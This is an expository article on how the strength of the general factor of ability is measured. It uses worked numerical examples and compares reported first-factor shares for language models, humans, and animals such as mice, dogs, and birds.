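# The strength of the general factor in language models, humans and animals

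## What a general factor is and how its strength is measured

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that summarises how test-takers differ across a set of tests. It appears when those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have studied it in humans for more than a century under the name g, and researchers have since looked for it in mice, dogs, birds, primates and, more recently, large language models. They usually measure its strength as the percentage of the total variance in scores (their spread around the average) that it accounts for. This is typically 40 to 50 percent in human test batteries, often lower in other animals, and roughly 65 to 90 percent in language models.

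Such a percentage can be calculated in several ways, each measuring something different. The same table of scores can correctly give 50 percent by one method, 62.5 percent by another and 80 percent by a third. It therefore helps to work through an example small enough to check by hand before comparing language models with humans and animals.

### From a table of scores to a first factor

Suppose eight people sit four tests. The scores are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic exact.

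| Test-taker | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 15 | 24 | 7 |
| B | 36 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| C | 30 | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| D | 30 | 12 | 24 | 7 |
| E | 30 | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| F | 30 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| G | 24 | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| H | 24 | 9 | 20 | 5 |

The four tests form the battery, and the eight people are the population. The tests use different scales, so the first step is to standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by its standard deviation. Each test then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the four tests have a total variance of 4.

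The correlation between two tests is the average product of their standardised scores. It is 1 when the standardised scores match exactly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Four tests make six pairs, and in this table every pair correlates at exactly 0.5. When all the tests in a set correlate positively across test-takers, the pattern is called a positive manifold. Individual test-takers can still do better on some tests than on others. B ties for the top score in vocabulary and is average at everything else, while D is average at vocabulary and sums and ties for first on the other two tests.

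The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, reported this pattern in boys at a preparatory school. He had their examination rankings in Classics, French, English and mathematics, and a ranking in music. He also tested how finely they could tell two tones apart on a monochord, a one-stringed instrument. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive, with an average of about 0.61. The lowest, 0.40, was between pitch discrimination and music, although both might be expected to depend on a good ear. Music correlated more strongly with Classics, at 0.63. The evidence was thin by modern standards. The chief correlation in this series came from 22 boys, and Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, remarks on how small the samples were. But many studies since have also found the positive manifold.

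Principal component analysis extracts a factor from the correlations by replacing the four columns with a single number for each person, the weighted sum of standardised scores that has the largest possible variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. Every pair of tests in the table above has the same correlation, so the best weights are also equal, at one half each. The resulting sum has a variance of 2.5, which is called the first eigenvalue. Dividing it by the total variance of 4 gives a first-factor share of 62.5 percent. Three further components, each with a variance of 0.5, account for the rest.

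When all the tests in a table correlate positively with each other, a pattern called a positive manifold, the first principal component always has positive weights on every test. A general factor of some size therefore follows mathematically from a positive manifold. We have to measure whether the correlations are all positive and how large they are.

### A share belongs to a population

The 62.5 percent describes how these eight people differ from one another, not how much of any one person's ability is general. It cannot be calculated for a single test-taker, because correlations require scores from several people. It also does not depend on how well the group scores overall, so adding ten points to everyone's arithmetic score would leave it unchanged.

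The first component's share depends on who is in the table. If we remove A, who is at or near the top on every test, and H, who does badly on three of the four, then three of the six correlations drop to zero and the other three to 0.42. The first component's share falls from 62.5 to 43 percent, although the abilities of the remaining six people haven't changed. Similarly, the share found in a study of schoolchildren, dogs or language models always depends on which ones were tested.

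### The equal-correlation case

The invented table is one instance of a general rule. Take p tests that all correlate equally at r, where r is positive. Add up each person's p standardised scores. The variance of this sum is the p variances of 1, plus r for each of the p(p − 1) ordered pairs of tests:

variance of the sum = p + p(p − 1)r

Principal component analysis requires squared weights that add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√p, which divides the variance by p. The first eigenvalue is therefore 1 + (p − 1)r. The total variance is p, and dividing by it gives the share:

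first-component share = r + (1 − r)/p

The remaining p − 1 eigenvalues all equal 1 − r. *Graph of Graphs* (2023), a statistics paper on networks of variables, gives a short matrix proof of the same result.

With r = 0.5 and four tests, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5 percent, as before. With twelve tests it gives 54 percent. The figure falls only because the battery is longer. The correlations are the same, and the tendency to do well or badly on all the tests is, in any ordinary sense, just as strong.

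The excess over r comes from variance specific to individual tests. A vocabulary score reflects what the test shares with the others, but also knowledge of words and some luck on the day. Principal component analysis weights the tests to capture as much variance as possible, whatever its source, so the weighted sum includes some of the variance specific to vocabulary along with the shared part.

Common factor analysis separates the two from the start. In its simplest form it treats each standardised score as

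score = loading × common factor + specific part

where the specific parts, which include measurement error, do not correlate with the factor or with one another. The loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the fraction of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. Two tests can correlate in this model only through the factor, so their correlation has to equal the product of their loadings. If all the correlations are r, every loading is √r and the factor takes a fraction r of each test's variance. At r = 0.5 that is 50 percent, for four tests or twelve or a hundred.

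Fitting a single common factor to Spearman's table gives loadings from 0.96 for Classics to 0.65 for music. The product rule therefore predicts a correlation of 0.62 between Classics and music, close to the 0.63 Spearman observed. The average squared loading is 0.63, so the factor accounts for 63 percent of the total variance, compared with 68 percent for the first principal component.

A gap of five points is small, and it nearly disappears in a long battery with high correlations. If twelve tests correlate at 0.8, the first principal component explains 82 percent of the variance and a common factor explains 80 percent. The gap is much larger in a short battery with weak correlations. For five tests that correlate at 0.2, the figures are 36 percent and 20 percent. Principal component analysis therefore overstates a weak general factor much more than a strong one, and if anything it makes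 two populations look more alike than they are.

### What chance produces

When r = 0, the formula gives 1/p rather than zero. With four uncorrelated tests, the first component still accounts for 25 percent of the variance, because the four components split the variance equally. Common factor analysis would correctly estimate the shared variance as zero.

This floor is higher in real samples. Tests that are unrelated in the population will still show some chance correlations in any finite group, and these inflate the first component because principal component analysis picks the direction of greatest variance. With five unrelated tests and only twenty test-takers, the first component typically accounts for about a third of the variance, compared with the 20 percent given by the formula.

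Parallel analysis is the standard guard against this. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real one, computes the eigenvalues of each, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the random tables would give (commonly, larger than 95 percent of them). This determines how many factors to keep, but not how much variance a factor should account for beyond that threshold.

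Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to the scores of 96 language model configurations on twelve benchmarks (standard tests). Each configuration was a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, well above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only the first factor was kept. An eigenvalue of 1.79 is 15 percent of the variance of twelve tests, nearly double the 8.3 percent that the 1/p rule gives. The threshold rises as the sample shrinks, and studies of animals often have far fewer than 96 subjects.

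### Group factors and omega hierarchical

A single common factor usually can't explain all the correlations between tests. Spearman thought at first that each test measured one general ability plus something specific to that test. Revelle recounts that later psychologists, including Cyril Burt and Louis Thurstone, showed that verbal tests correlate with one another more than a general factor can explain, and so do spatial tests. A factor that only some of the tests share is called a group factor.

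Suppose a battery has three verbal, three numerical and three spatial tests. Tests from the same group correlate at 0.6, and tests from different groups at 0.4. Two models are commonly used to describe this structure. A hierarchical model puts the tests at the bottom, three group factors above them, and a general factor at the top to account for the correlations between the group factors. The general factor is therefore related to the tests only through the group factors. A bifactor model lets every test load directly on the general factor and, separately, on its own group factor.

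The Schmid–Leiman transformation converts the first picture into the second. In the nine-test battery, each test loads 0.77 on its group factor, and each group factor loads 0.82 on the general factor. Multiplying the two gives the test's loading on the general factor, 0.63. The square of that loading is 0.4, so 40 percent of each test's variance is general. Another 20 percent is specific to the group, and the remaining 40 percent is specific to the test.

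If the group factors are left out, a single common factor fitted to the same nine tests accounts for more of the variance, 45 percent, because it also captures some of the extra correlation within the groups. The first principal component accounts for 51 percent.

When the model includes group factors, a researcher can also calculate the general factor's share of the common variance instead of the total variance. Here that is 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Because this measure leaves out test-specific variance, it can be high even when the tests share very little, and in a model with only one factor it is always 100 percent.

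Omega hierarchical is the proportion of variance in the total score that is due to the general factor. The total score is the sum of all the test scores, much like an IQ score or a leaderboard average. In a sum, the specific parts of different tests partly cancel, since someone lucky on one test may be unlucky on the next, while the general part adds up across tests. For the nine tests, the variance of the sum is 41.4, of which the general factor contributes 32.4, the group factors 5.4 and the specific parts 3.6. Omega hierarchical is therefore 32.4/41.4, or 0.78.

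The table sets these measures side by side for three batteries. All the figures follow from the stated correlations.

| Measure | What it counts | Four tests, all at 0.5 | Twelve tests, all at 0.5 | Nine tests in three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | Largest variance of any weighted sum, test-specific variance included, out of total variance | 62.5% | 54% | 51% |
| General factor, of total variance | Variance the general factor accounts for, averaged over tests | 50% | 50% | 40% |
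| General factor, of common variance | The general factor's part of what the tests share | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Omega hierarchical | The general factor's part of the variance in the summed score | 80% | 92% | 78% |

When the battery grows from four tests to twelve, omega hierarchical rises from 0.80 to 0.92, but the principal component's share of the variance falls, because the two statistics measure different things. An omega of 0.92 means that the total score is a good stand-in for the general factor, even though half the variance in each separate test comes from other sources. Researchers who validate questionnaires often want a total score they can use this way. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory*, for example, takes one total score to be enough if omega hierarchical is at least 0.80 and the general factor accounts for at least 70 percent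 of the common variance, and treats both cut-offs as rules of thumb. The nine-test battery falls just short of both.

Parallel analysis can also mislead on a battery like this one. The nine tests have a first eigenvalue of 4.6, followed by two of 1.0. Random data of the same size would normally produce a second eigenvalue above 1, so the method would usually keep only the general factor, even though the battery was built with three groups of tests. A result of "one factor" means that no further factor stood out from noise in this analysis, and smaller clusters may still exist.

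Zhu's benchmark scores show how much the measures can differ on real data. The first principal component accounts for 79.4 percent of total variance. The equal-correlation formula gives a similar figure, 81 percent, using only the average rank correlation between benchmarks (0.79) and the number of tests (twelve). Zhu's headline figure of 74.5 percent is the first factor's share of common variance when the analysis extracts three factors. The same factor accounts for 65 percent of total variance, since its squared loadings add up to 7.79 over twelve tests.

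That last figure is lower than one would expect from correlations of this size because Zhu extracted three factors, which assigned 2.34 units of shared variance to a second factor that parallel analysis would not have kept. Zhu extracted three because a single factor accounts for 100 percent of the common variance by definition. All three numbers are correct, but only the 79.4 can be compared with a principal component from a human or animal study.

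### A statistical summary or a cause

The discussion so far treats g as a number that summarizes a table of correlations. Many people who use the term mean something stronger, a capacity inside the mind that contributes to performance on every task and so causes the correlations. Factor analysis produces the summary, but showing that such a capacity exists requires a different kind of evidence.

Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, distinguish reflective from formative models by the direction of causation. In a reflective model, g is a real attribute that varies between people and causes their test performance. In a formative model, g is a consequence of the performance, just as a consumer price index goes up because prices go up. Conway and colleagues criticize psychologists since Spearman for mistaking statistical models for psychological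 theories. The mistake is easy to make because a diagram of a fitted factor model has arrows running from g to the tests whether or not those arrows correspond to anything in the head.

Spearman was in places more careful than this criticism suggests. He wrote of a "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which leaves open whether there is one function or several, and he put off discussing its psychological nature until more was known. Most researchers accept that a g factor can describe the positive manifold, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* notes, but they still disagree about what the factor means.

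A general factor is derived from differences between test-takers, so finding one doesn't establish that a single capacity operates within each of them. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a standard adult intelligence test, describes the theory of general intelligence as making this inference. A single process that works better in some people than in others would produce a general factor, but so would other things. For language models, size is an obvious candidate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the abilities factor models extract from benchmark scores can be little more than proxies for a language model's number of parameters, the adjustable values set during training.

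In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the best-known rival account for humans, which is that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small mental processes. Suppose each test uses a random half of a large pool of unrelated, equally important processes. Any two tests will then share about a quarter of the pool, which is half of what each one uses, so they will correlate at about 0.5. Across four such tests, a common factor accounts for 50 percent of the variance and the first principal component for 62.5 percent, the same figures that a single general ability would give.

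## The human figure of 40 to 50 percent

The usual figure for humans goes back largely to *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), in which the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 sets of test scores that researchers had collected over the twentieth century. Carroll found a general factor even in data from psychologists such as Louis Thurstone, whose theories had seemed to leave no room for one.

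Most later statements of the figure rely on Carroll. *Ten things I hated about intelligence research* (Deary, 2003) puts the general factor at about 40 to 50 percent of the variance when a large sample takes a varied battery of tests. *Genetic foundations of human intelligence* (Deary, Johnson and Houlihan, 2009) gives the same range and adds "or even more". *The neuroscience of human intelligence differences* (Deary, Penke and Johnson, 2010) gives 40 percent or more for batteries of 10 to 15 tasks, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) gives around 40 percent, sometimes more. Ian Deary, a psychologist at Edinburgh, is an author of all four papers, and they summarise overlapping evidence, so they are not independent measurements.

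Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist who spent much of his career defending g, put the average loading of mental tests on g at about 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The average squared loading is the square of the mean loading plus the variance of the loadings, or 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38. This gives another estimate of g's share of the variance in test scores, about 38 percent.

### The correlations behind the figure

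Deary and colleagues chose their 2009 example because it was ordinary. More than 2,000 American children, fairly representative of the country, took ten tests from the WISC-IV, a standard intelligence test for children. The analysis included a general factor and four group factors: verbal comprehension, nonverbal reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.47 to 0.72, and it accounted for 38 percent of the variance in an average test. The group factors together accounted for about 15 percent, and 46 percent was unique to single tests. For vocabulary, the general factor accounted for 50 percent of the variance and the verbal factor for 19 percent. For Block Design, in which children copy patterns with coloured cubes, the general factor accounted for 42 percent, and 49 percent was specific to that test.

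These loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.41 between tests and an omega hierarchical (the general factor's share of the variance in the summed score) of about 0.82. Fifteen tests with similar loadings would raise omega hierarchical to about 0.85.

A second example is a Scottish sample that took the eleven subtests of the WAIS-R, an adult test from the same Wechsler family. All 55 correlations between subtests were positive, ranging from 0.14 between digit span and object assembly (a jigsaw task) to 0.72 between vocabulary and general information. The average was 0.42. The first principal component accounted for 48 percent of the variance, and a single common factor for about 43 percent.

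The same ordinary table of human scores can give a figure at either end of the 40 to 50 percent range, depending on the method. To explain 50 percent of the variance in eleven tests, a principal component requires an average correlation of 0.45 between the tests, and a common factor requires 0.50.

Short batteries widen the range further. UK Biobank, a large British health study, gave its volunteers a few brief cognitive tests. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, the first principal component of four of these tests accounts for 55 percent of the variance, and a common factor accounts for 40 percent. The equal-correlation formula predicts this gap for four tests that correlate at 0.4, since 0.4 + 0.6/4 is 0.55. A range of 40 to 60 percent makes sense if it includes principal components from batteries this short.

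| Battery | Tests | Average correlation | First principal component | General factor, by common factor analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 4 | 0.40 | 55% | 40% |
| WISC-IV, American children | 10 | 0.41 | 47% | 38% |
| WAIS-R, Scottish sample | 11 | 0.42 | 48% | 43% |

The average correlations are nearly the same in all three rows. The WISC-IV has the lowest figure in the last column because that analysis assigned some of the shared variance to group factors.

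### Ninety-seven samples from outside the West

Much of the evidence for g comes from Western countries, and some psychologists have doubted that it would appear elsewhere. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) searched for existing test data from non-Western, non-industrialised countries. Warne explained in Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence* that they chose these countries because a trait peculiar to Western samples would be least likely to appear there. They gathered 97 samples from 31 countries, covering 52,340 people.

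Each sample had scores on at least four cognitive tasks. Most tasks were standard intelligence measures, but some were less usual, such as whether children would play with unfamiliar toys after watching someone use them (Fradera, 2018, *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that “general intelligence” is a human universal*). The samples were mostly small, with a median of 170 people, and 62 of the 97 consisted wholly or mainly of under-18s, according to notes on the paper that Warne posted to the annotation site Hypothes.is (2019).

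Warne and Burningham ran an exploratory factor analysis on each sample, using a rotation (promax) that allows factors to correlate with one another. The choice of how many factors to keep can make g easier or harder to find, so they preregistered two rules for making it. The first was a stricter version of the rule that a factor's eigenvalue should exceed 1. The second was to remove components one at a time and stop when the remaining correlations between the tests were smallest. When a sample produced more than one factor, they factor-analysed those factors to see whether a general factor lay above them.

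A single factor emerged at the first stage in 71 of the 97 samples, or 73 percent. Of the other 26, 23 produced a single factor at the second stage. One produced more than one second-stage factor, but only under one of the two rules, and for the last two the second stage was impossible to carry out. In total, 94 of the 97 samples produced a general factor. This doesn't show that the factor is the same everywhere, and Warne and Burningham expressly rule out using these data to compare average ability between countries.

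The first factor accounted for 45.9 percent of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points. If the shares are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the samples fell below 33 percent or above 59. Some of that spread must come from chance, given the sample sizes, and some from the choice of tests. The highest share, 86.3 percent, came from a battery of three written verbal tests and one test of numerical ability. In his notes on Hypothes.is, Warne gives correlations of 0.72 to 0.89 among the verbal tests and 0.72 to 0.81 between those and the numerical test. He considers a very strong first factor almost inevitable with correlations like these.

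That extreme case also suggests how the percentages were calculated. With those correlations, one common factor could account for at most about 84 percent of the variance, whereas a first principal component could account for 86. Warne and Burningham appear to have used the principal component percentages, which factor analysis software commonly prints before it extracts any common factors. If so, the 45.9 percent average is a principal component figure too. It would correspond to an average correlation of 0.40 in a battery of ten tests, but only 0.32 in a battery of five.

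### Weaker correlations at higher ability

Charles Spearman noticed in the 1920s that tests correlated less strongly among able people than among less able ones, and called this a law of diminishing returns. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel rediscovered it in 1989 when they grouped people who had taken the Wechsler tests by ability. The average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78 to about 0.4 among those above 122. With eleven tests, these correlations would give a first principal component that explains 73 percent of the variance in the lowest group and 45 percent in the highest. A low-scoring human group can therefore have a first component as large as some of those reported for language models.

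The largest review, *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017), combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research and found that both correlations between tests and g loadings fell as ability rose. The effect stayed nearly constant over the century.

Individual studies are less consistent. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, with between 800 and 4,000 children in each analysis. They split the children at the median on one test and took the first principal component of the other three. This component accounted for more of the variance in the low-ability half at every age, but the difference was statistically significant mainly at age 7, and at that age mainly in girls.

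A median split loses information because it treats a child just above the median the same as one at the very top. Newer studies instead use nonlinear factor analysis, which adds the square of g to the model as a second predictor of each test score (*Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*). A negative coefficient on the squared term means each further increase in g brings a smaller gain on the test, so g accounts for less of the variance among high scorers. In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025) applied nonlinear methods to 4,129 people from the German Wechsler standardisation samples and found that g weakened as ability rose at all ages, most of all in young adults.

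The pattern may partly reflect disturbances that lower test scores, such as illness, low motivation or trouble with the language. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated scores that a disturbance had lowered by different amounts in different people. Someone who is ill on the day does worse on every test, so such people collect at the bottom of the distribution and raise the correlations there, even if g is equally strong at all levels of ability. The simulation shows that this could happen, but not that it explains the effect in real data.

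### Narrow samples and mixed ages

Even if g worked identically at every level of ability, its share of the variance would depend on how widely the sample varied in g. Suppose g accounts for 45 percent of the variance in each test in the general population, and a researcher recruits only people who are above average on g. The upper half of a normal distribution has 36 percent of the variance of the whole, so the variance due to g falls from 0.45 to 0.16, while the other 0.55 stays the same. g's share is now 0.16/(0.16 + 0.55), or 23 percent. In a sample with twice the general population's variance in g, the share would rise to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.55), or 62 percent.

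The lower half of the distribution also gives 23 percent, because the two halves are mirror images. Range restriction alone therefore can't produce the difference Detterman and Daniel found between low and high groups of equal width.

University students are the most familiar narrow sample in psychology. Deary complains that their scores are high and bunched together, which makes correlations from such samples too low. Reaction time research relied heavily on students, and reviews of it found an average correlation of −0.22 between decision time and intelligence. In a representative sample of 55-year-olds, reaction time on a similar task correlated with intelligence at −0.49.

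A sample can also be too mixed. *Cognitive impairment in the schizophrenia spectrum* is an extreme case, because it pooled healthy people with patients, their relatives and people at high risk of psychosis. The first principal component accounted for between 36 and 81 percent of the variance, depending on which of ten combinations of tests was used. The mixture of people probably raised the correlations, but the choice of tests evidently mattered a great deal as well.

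Pooling children of different ages greatly raises the correlations between tests, because children improve at almost everything as they grow. If two tests correlate at 0.4 among children of the same age, and age accounts for half the variance of each test in a group of six- to twelve-year-olds, the correlation in the whole group is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7. The Wechsler tests avoid this by scoring each child against others of the same age.

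Pooling adults of different ages can raise or lower the correlations between tests. Vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady with age, while speed, memory and abstract reasoning decline, as Deary and colleagues describe in their 2021 review. If age accounts for 30 percent of the variance in two declining tests, pooling raises a correlation of 0.4 between them to 0.58. But the correlation of either test with vocabulary falls from 0.4 to 0.33, because age adds variance to that test but not to vocabulary.

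The strength of g may also change with age. Blum and Holling found that loadings rise with age on average, but the trend in the German Wechsler data appears to reverse more than once. *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026) reports that g in those data weakened from early childhood to the first school years, strengthened from about age eight into early adulthood, and weakened again from the thirties to about sixty.

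### The fairest human yardstick

Studies of language models often report the share of variance explained by the first principal component, so the human figure should use the same measure. It should come from a varied battery with about as many tests as the models had benchmarks, taken by people who cover the normal range of ability, with the effect of age removed. The WISC-IV sample comes closest. Its first component accounts for about 47 percent of the variance over ten tests, and the same average correlation would give 46 percent over twelve, the number of benchmarks Zhu used. The average from Warne and Burningham's 97 samples is also 46 percent, though it mixes batteries of different lengths.

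Some large samples give lower figures. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* reports a first component that explains about 40 percent of the variance in COGENT, a set of genetic research cohorts that took eight tests on average. This implies an average correlation between tests of 0.31. A language model study that uses a single common factor should be compared with a human figure of a little over 40 percent, and one that separates out group factors first should be compared with about 38 percent. Measurement error in the tests lowers all of these figures.

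## General factors in mice, dogs, birds and other animals

To look for a general factor in animals, researchers give several tasks to many individuals of one species, much as they do with people. The first factor usually accounts for 20 to 45 percent of the variance, and in a few studies it accounts for more than it does in humans. These percentages overstate the similarity to humans, because most animal batteries have only three to five tasks, which inflates the first principal component. The tasks correlate at about 0.2 on average, half the human figure.

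### A learning battery for mice

In 2003 Louis Matzel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues tested 56 mice on five kinds of learning. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a later account of the work, lists them: fear conditioning (learning that a signal means something unpleasant is coming), passive avoidance (learning to stay put to avoid something unpleasant), path integration (navigating by keeping track of one's own movements), odour discrimination, and spatial navigation. The researchers chose a genetically mixed strain because laboratory mice are often nearly identical genetically. Scores on all the tasks correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38 percent of the variance.

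Wass, Sauce and colleagues (2018) used a similar battery from the same laboratory in *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*. They tested 98 mice on a maze of connected alleys, a water maze in which the mouse swims to a platform, passive avoidance and odour discrimination. They scored each mouse on how quickly it improved at each task during training.

There are several ways to turn a series of right and wrong choices into a learning speed. van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019), in *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, fitted an S-shaped curve to each pheasant's choices, so that the probability of a correct choice on trial t was

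probability = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁t))

where b₀ sets the starting level and b₁ the rate of improvement. The bird's score was the trial at which its curve reached 80 percent. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives t = (ln 4 − b₀)/b₁. A bird that starts at chance (b₀ = 0) and improves at a rate of 0.05 gets there after about 28 trials.

### Why the mouse figures disagree

Published estimates of the share of variance explained by the first factor in mice range from below 30 percent to about 60 percent. Some of the differences come from the choice of method. Wass and colleagues reported 31 percent for their 98 mice and 43 percent for another 32 mice on the same four tasks, although the average correlation between tasks was 0.23 in both groups. A principal component analysis of the larger group's correlations gives 44 percent. The paper labels both analyses as principal components,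 but the loadings behind the 31 percent figure are those of a common factor analysis.

The 38 percent from 2003 fits the same pattern. If that figure comes from a principal component analysis, the five tasks had an average correlation of at most 0.23. Michael Galsworthy and colleagues found 41 percent in another laboratory in 2005, according to *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024).

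Pooled estimates are lower. In *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) report that the general factor explains a weighted average of 27 percent of the variance across 1,144 mice. An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers found 32 percent, based on 28 results dating back to the early twentieth century. The 27 percent average combines principal components with common factors, and some mouse batteries had as many as nine tasks. When tasks correlate at 0.23, the first principal component explains 42 percent of the variance with four tasks but 32 percent with nine.

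The figures of 55 to 60 percent come from two older studies by the psychologist Charles Locurto and his co-workers. In one, published in 1998, Locurto and Scanlon described the result as a spatial learning factor. Tasks that all involve navigation are likely to correlate more strongly than a mixed set. Locurto's group later gave 60 mice six cognitive measures that differed in the type of problem and in what motivated the animal. Blackburn and colleagues report that no general factor emerged and that the measures split into three pairs.

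### Weak correlations behind ordinary percentages

The average correlation between tasks is a better guide than the first-factor share, because it doesn't depend on the number of tests in the battery. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.087 to 0.287. Animals that do well on one task therefore tend to do slightly better on others, but even the top of the interval is well below the correlation of 0.4 typical of human tests.

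The equal-correlation formula converts these averages into the first-component shares that researchers usually report.

| Number of tasks | Correlation 0.087 | Correlation 0.185 | Correlation 0.287 | Human tests, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 46% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 27% | 35% | 43% | 52% |
| 10 | 18% | 27% | 36% | 46% |

In a typical animal study with five tasks, the general factor should explain about 35 percent of the variance, as many studies report. With three tasks it should explain 46 percent, the same as Warne and Burningham's human average. A common factor analysis would give 18.5 percent in both cases.

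The table assumes samples large enough for chance correlations to be negligible, but many animal samples are too small for that. Five unrelated tasks given to 11 animals would typically produce a first component that accounts for about 37 percent of the variance. The first factor reported for a sample of 11 spotted bowerbirds accounts for 44 percent.

Poirier and colleagues concluded that the evidence for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. They suggested analysing the tasks together in a mixed model that treats each task as a separate trait, instead of reducing them all to one factor. When they did this with a dataset where they knew how the animals were related, they found genetic links between abilities that a single factor would have hidden.

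### Three figures for the same dogs

The best-known figure for dogs comes from *A general intelligence factor in dogs* (Arden and Adams, 2016), where a higher-order factor, one that sits above narrower abilities, explained 17 percent of the variance in about 65 border collies' scores. In *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) object that the battery had only three tasks, one of them with low reliability, and that using a single breed limits how much the dogs can differ.

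Bognár and colleagues gave 129 mixed-breed and purebred dogs seven cognitive tasks. These included following a person's pointing gesture to hidden food, getting treats out of a wobbling toy, and reaching food in a box whose opening moved from trial to trial. They dropped measures on which the same dog scored inconsistently and those that did not load on the common factor, which left five measures. The first common factor accounted for 30 percent of the variance, or 28 percent after they removed the effect of age.

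Their published results can also be used to calculate two other estimates of the general factor's strength. The first eigenvalue for the five measures is 2.14, so the first principal component accounts for 43 percent of the variance. The measures form two group factors, problem solving and learning, which correlate at 0.47. A general factor placed above those two accounts for about 20 percent of the variance in the measures, close to the 17 percent for the border collies. The estimate for the same dogs is thus 43, 30 or 20 percent, depending on the method. Dropping the measures that did not load probably raised all three figures.

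Bognár and colleagues checked the structure by comparing three models on retests of 72 of the dogs. The model with both group factors and a general factor fitted best, but its advantage was slim. After they removed the effect of age, one of their two indexes for comparing models (the one that usually penalises complexity more heavily) slightly favoured a model with two unrelated abilities and no general factor.

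### Magpies, pheasants and pigeons

The Western Australian magpie long had one of the strongest general factors reported for any animal. In 2018 Benjamin Ashton and colleagues found that one component accounted for 65 percent of the variance in scores on four tasks, which requires the tasks to correlate at about 0.5. Blackburn and colleagues tested the same wild population again in 2022. They again used a colour-learning task and a spatial memory task, along with one in which the bird chose the larger of two amounts of cheese. In the fourth task, which was social, the bird watched a person hide food in one of eight wells and then had to find it.

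Among the 36 birds that finished all four tasks, the first component accounted for 41 percent of the variance. None of the six correlations between tasks was statistically significant, and the social task loaded mainly on a separate component. With 36 birds and four unrelated tasks, the first component would typically account for about 34 percent, so 41 percent is only moderately above chance. When Blackburn and colleagues shuffled the scores among the birds 10,000 times, the average loading in the real data, 0.61, was just above the upper limit for the shuffled data, 0.58.

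Van Horik and colleagues had one of the largest bird samples, with 111 pheasants that completed all four tasks. Each bird learned that one colour marked a mealworm, then that the other colour did, and then repeated both stages with a new pair of colours. Although the tasks were very similar, the average correlation between them was only 0.13, and learning the first pair of colours correlated at 0.06 with learning the second. Van Horik and colleagues report that the first factor accounts for 36 percent of the variance, but their published loadings, which come from a common factor analysis, give 17.5 percent. The 36 percent is almost certainly the share of the first principal component.

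Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, adapting when the rewarded colour changed, remembering a colour over a delay, and reaction time. With every task included, the first component accounted for 36 percent of the variance, but reaction time loaded negatively on it. Without reaction time, all the loadings were positive and the share rose to 44 or 45 percent. But two of the four remaining scores came from the same memory task, and the picture task loaded only weakly. With so few birds, the first component of four unrelated scores would typically account for about 39 percent. The pigeons ranged from 1 to 18 years old, and the older ones had usually taken part in many more experiments.

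### Fish, honeybees and a proposed law

In 2007 the psychologist Christopher Chabris proposed a Law of General Intelligence. It holds that measures of cognitive ability "tend to correlate positively across individuals", and that the first factor accounts for a substantial fraction of the variance if the tasks and subjects are varied enough. Chabris expected it to apply even to insects. The average correlation that Poirier and colleagues found weakly supports the first claim. The second is hard to refute, because the law sets no threshold for "substantial" and the first principal component of three tasks always accounts for at least a third of the variance.

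Prentice and colleagues (2022) gave 80 guppies three learning tasks and found a factor that accounted for 57 percent of the variance. If this figure works like a principal component share, an average correlation of only about 0.36 between the tasks would produce it, so the result may be weaker evidence for the law than it looks.

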